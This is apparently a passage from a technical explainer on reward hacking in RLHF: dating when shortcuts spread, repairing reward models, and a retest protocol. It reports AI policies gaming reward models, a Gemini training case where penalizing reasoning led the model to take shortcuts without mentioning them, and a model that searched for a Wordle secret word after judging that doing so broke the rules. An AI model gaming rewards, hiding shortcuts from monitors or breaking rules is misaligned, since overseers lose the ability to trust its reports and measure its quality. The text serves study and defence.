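Reward gained before a shortcut began to spread cannot have come from that shortcut. A developer who knows when it began to spread can also restart training from a checkpoint just before then, without repeating the whole run.

The researchers defined the onset as the first step at which two measures, smoothed over five steps, both exceeded their thresholds. The measures were the gap between the total reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. Because any single threshold would be arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. The table gives the most common result and the full range. The range is widest for the three-part layout because it spread gradually. Qwen3-4B produced this layout only 66% of the time even when prompted for it directly, compared with at least 95% for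 each of the other features.

An auditor of an ordinary run has no clean score for comparison, so the researchers gave AI agents only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, and asked them to find the onset. The successful agents sampled answers from the beginning, middle and end of the run, guessed which feature had spread, counted it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then looked closely at the stretch where the count rose. On the health run with a bonus for "feel free", one agent placed the onset at step 91, the same step as the reference.

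Another agent, working on the "empower" run, compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It recognized the shortcut but dated it to step 631, the end of the run, instead of the reference date of step 116. The habit was obvious by the last checkpoint, but the agent couldn't tell from that when it had spread. A developer who believed the agent's date would attribute 515 steps of inflated reward to better answers, and might restart from a checkpoint where the policy already had the habit.

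Examining more checkpoints does not help much if nobody compares them. A monitor that judged 16 evenly spaced checkpoints one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs, whether or not it saw the scores. The best agent cost about five cents per run, and its dates fell outside the reference ranges by a total of only 11 steps across the six runs. These shortcuts left plain traces in the text, though, and a gradual shift towards confident but unsupported claims would be harder to count.

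### Repairing the reward model against a named feature

In most RLHF, the reward model learned the shortcut from people's preferences. There is no separate bonus to switch off, so the developer has to change the reward model before testing again. That change may reduce the model's dependence on spurious features in general, or only on the ones the developer thought of.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, propose a method that they call causal rewards. The developer names a feature, such as length, and sorts answers into groups by it. Training then minimizes

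$$\text{preference loss} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in group $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test the method, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained policies on the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%, or to 19.78% when the researchers applied it separately to preferred and rejected answers. This measure can overstate the penalty's effect, because it doesn't count a prompt if 49 of its 50 answers contain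 the phrase.

The penalty makes reward statistically independent of the feature, which is not the same as removing the feature's effect on reward. If long answers are more often correct, even a reward model that responds only to correctness will score them higher on average, and the penalty would push against that difference. Applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers should reduce the problem, since correct answers are then mostly compared with other correct answers.

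Even that version can reduce accuracy. In one test, the policy classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic. When the topic was music, the separate penalties cut a measure of bias from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74% to 56%. The single penalty raised accuracy to 88% but only reduced the bias to 9.52. On restaurant reviews, the separate penalties improved both bias and accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off for later work. They tested only features they had named during training, so their results are not evidence about other features.

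### Repairs that name no spurious feature

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Crome, a method that instead has a language model list the qualities a good answer to each question needs, such as accuracy. Crome then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, and trains the reward model to prefer the better version.

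A second kind of training pair teaches the reward model what to ignore. The researchers take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. In one example, two summaries of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about computer cables. Neither is any use there, so the reward model should score them equally. For these pairs the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

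where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. If one summary is longer or better formatted, the reward model has to learn not to pay for that, and nobody had to name length or formatting.

Crome was tested on many features that its training did not specify. The benchmark alters text in 23 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing it or changing the punctuation. Crome improved accuracy on 21 of them, and the median change across all 23 was a gain of 5.6 points. On one of the other two, which appends code, accuracy fell by 31.1 points. The reward model had become less dependent on spurious features in general, but an average would hide at least one large exception.

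Crome also did well when the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, picking it 83% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary reward model. But when the researchers trained policies with DPO on answers ranked by each reward model, the Crome policy's answers were only slightly shorter on average than the ordinary policy's (by less than 4%). The Crome policy won more often in comparisons that adjust for length (59.9% against 52.4%), so the repair seems to have improved the content of long answers without making them much shorter. Tests of the reward model alone would not have shown this.

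Yang and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of feature inside the reward model. Their method, CausalRM, splits the model's internal summary of an answer into one part of 128 numbers and another of 512, and computes the reward from only the smaller part. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the larger part, while training adjusts the split to make that predictor fail. Information about preferences should end up in the smaller part and everything else in the larger one.

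The split can fail to isolate a spurious feature that predicts preferences very well. If raters tended to choose long answers, the larger part must contain no information about length, or the second predictor would succeed. Length then goes into the part that determines the reward. The paper includes a proof that the split can recover the true causes of reward, but the proof assumes data from several environments in which the spurious features vary and the link between quality and reward stays the same. The training procedure does not use separate environments. Limiting how much information the smaller part can hold may keep some spurious features out, but only tests can show whether it does.

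Yang and colleagues tested two such features. Among preferred answers to mathematics problems, CausalRM's average reward varied with length by a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for a reward model trained with the causal-rewards penalty on length. When they planted a stock opening phrase in the preference data, CausalRM's accuracy fell by 1.7 points and an ordinary reward model's by 11.4. CausalRM has an advantage over causal rewards because neither feature had to be specified in advance. But both features are well-known suspected shortcuts, so the results provide little evidence about how CausalRM handles obscure ones.

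In a third test, the researchers changed only the final answer of correct solutions to a wrong one, to see whether the reward model still responded to correctness. CausalRM lowered its score in 86% of cases, an ordinary reward model in 65%, and InfoRM, an earlier method for filtering out irrelevant information, in only 29%.

That last figure predicted a problem that appeared in policy training. The starting policy got 66.9% of final answers right on two standard sets of problems. Training on CausalRM raised this to 74.0% and training on the ordinary reward model raised it to 67.8%, but training on InfoRM lowered it to 48.0%. The InfoRM policy often cut its solutions short or left out the final answer in the required format. A reward model whose score hardly changes with the final answer gives a policy little reward for writing one. Testing a reward model with changed final answers takes minutes,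 so a developer should do it before training a policy.

### Repairs that only improve the measurement

A fix can hide a shortcut without stopping the policy from using it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

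The penalty applied to what the model wrote about a shortcut, so the model could avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Written reasoning was already an unreliable way to detect shortcuts (it was the weakest of the methods compared in the tests of gradient fingerprints), and the penalty made it less reliable. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

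Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also trained on a signal that developers normally keep for monitoring, with a better outcome. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. The signal came from probes, small classifiers that estimate a property of a text from a model's internal activations. One pair of probes finds factual claims and estimates whether each is false. When this pair flags a claim, the policy can keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction dealt with the problem, and their estimate forms part of the reward. The probes learned from labels supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

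With this system running, the trained policy made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction came from the corrections. Only 10 of the 58 points came from a drop in the policy's own tendency to make false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which also influenced what it wrote next, and 13 came from the claims that the corrections fixed. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so crediting the whole 58% to training would greatly overstate the effect of training.

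The probes' scores were still informative after the policy had trained on them. In the full system, the policy wrote 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim, and the one with the highest probe score was used. Generating only one correction made the results slightly worse. If the policy had learned to write corrections that scored well without being better, picking the highest-scoring one should not have helped.

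Two differences from the Google case probably explain this. First, the reward probes used the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text during training, so the policy could change its text but not how the frozen copy represented it. Google's penalty was based on the model's reasoning, which the model could change directly. Second, the probes rewarded successful retractions and corrections, whereas Google's penalty in effect rewarded the model for staying silent.

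A frozen probe is still a learned reward, and longer training might produce false corrections that it accepts. Prasad and colleagues show that a signal can survive one training run, but they don't show that it is safe to train on. The final check should use something other than the probe, such as people who look up the claims.

### A retest protocol

To know whether a repair worked, a developer has to separate its effect from the side effects of retraining, then check that the policy has not learned another shortcut.

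1. **Write down the prediction.** Before training, state which feature should become rarer, how far the original reward model's score should fall, and what should happen to quality.
2. **Make a placebo.** Retrain one copy of the reward model with the repair and another on the same amount of similar data without it, as in the experiments with planted price changes. Give both the same spread of scores.
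3. **Check the reward models first.** Lengthen answers, delete headings or do whatever the suspected feature requires, and confirm that the repaired model responds less than the placebo. Then introduce plain errors and confirm that it still penalizes them.
4. **Train both policies from the same checkpoint.** Choose one from before the onset of the shortcut, and keep the prompts, settings and number of steps the same. Repeat each run with several random seeds. If two placebo runs differ by as much as the placebo and repaired runs do, the comparison has settled nothing.
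5. **Keep one measure out of everything.** The judge for the final comparison should not have supplied rewards, labels or rewritten answers, or helped to choose a checkpoint. If Gemini wrote the training pairs for a repair, for example, another model or human experts should do the final grading.
6. **Look for a replacement.** Compare the two policies' answers for features that became more common in the repaired run, including features on no list of suspects. Do this at several checkpoints up to the end, since some edits to a reward model reduced rent in the first 30 steps and increased it by step 200.

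A model can move to another shortcut after one is closed, even when it isn't being trained. In one Wordle game recorded by Roth and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the program filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It concluded that using this would break the rules, then searched for where the program stored the word.

In a hypothetical retest, a developer suspects that length is the shortcut, repairs the reward model, and trains a placebo policy and a repaired policy from the same starting point. All scores are on the same scale.

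| | Starting policy | Placebo run | Repaired run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model used in that run | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Score from the original reward model | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gold reward | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Words per answer | 200 | 400 | 210 |
| Bold phrases per answer | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The repair removed nearly all of the growth in length. The original reward model's score fell by 0.4 compared with the placebo, but the gold reward did not fall. That 0.4 therefore depended on the reward for length and did not reflect better answers. If the gold reward had also fallen, some of the extra words would have been improving the answers, and the developer would have needed a narrower repair aimed at padding.

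The repaired policy trained on the repaired reward model's score, which rose by 0.9. By that score, its rent is 0.5, only slightly below the 0.6 measured before the repair. The original reward model's score gives a rent of 0.2, which is misleading because the repaired policy never trained on it. Bold type has tripled compared with the placebo, so it is the obvious shortcut to suspect, though it may only have spread along with something else. The developer can test this by deleting the bold type from the repaired policy's answers and scoring them again. If the repaired reward model's score drops and the gold reward does not, bold type has replaced length as the shortcut, and the reward model needs another repair.
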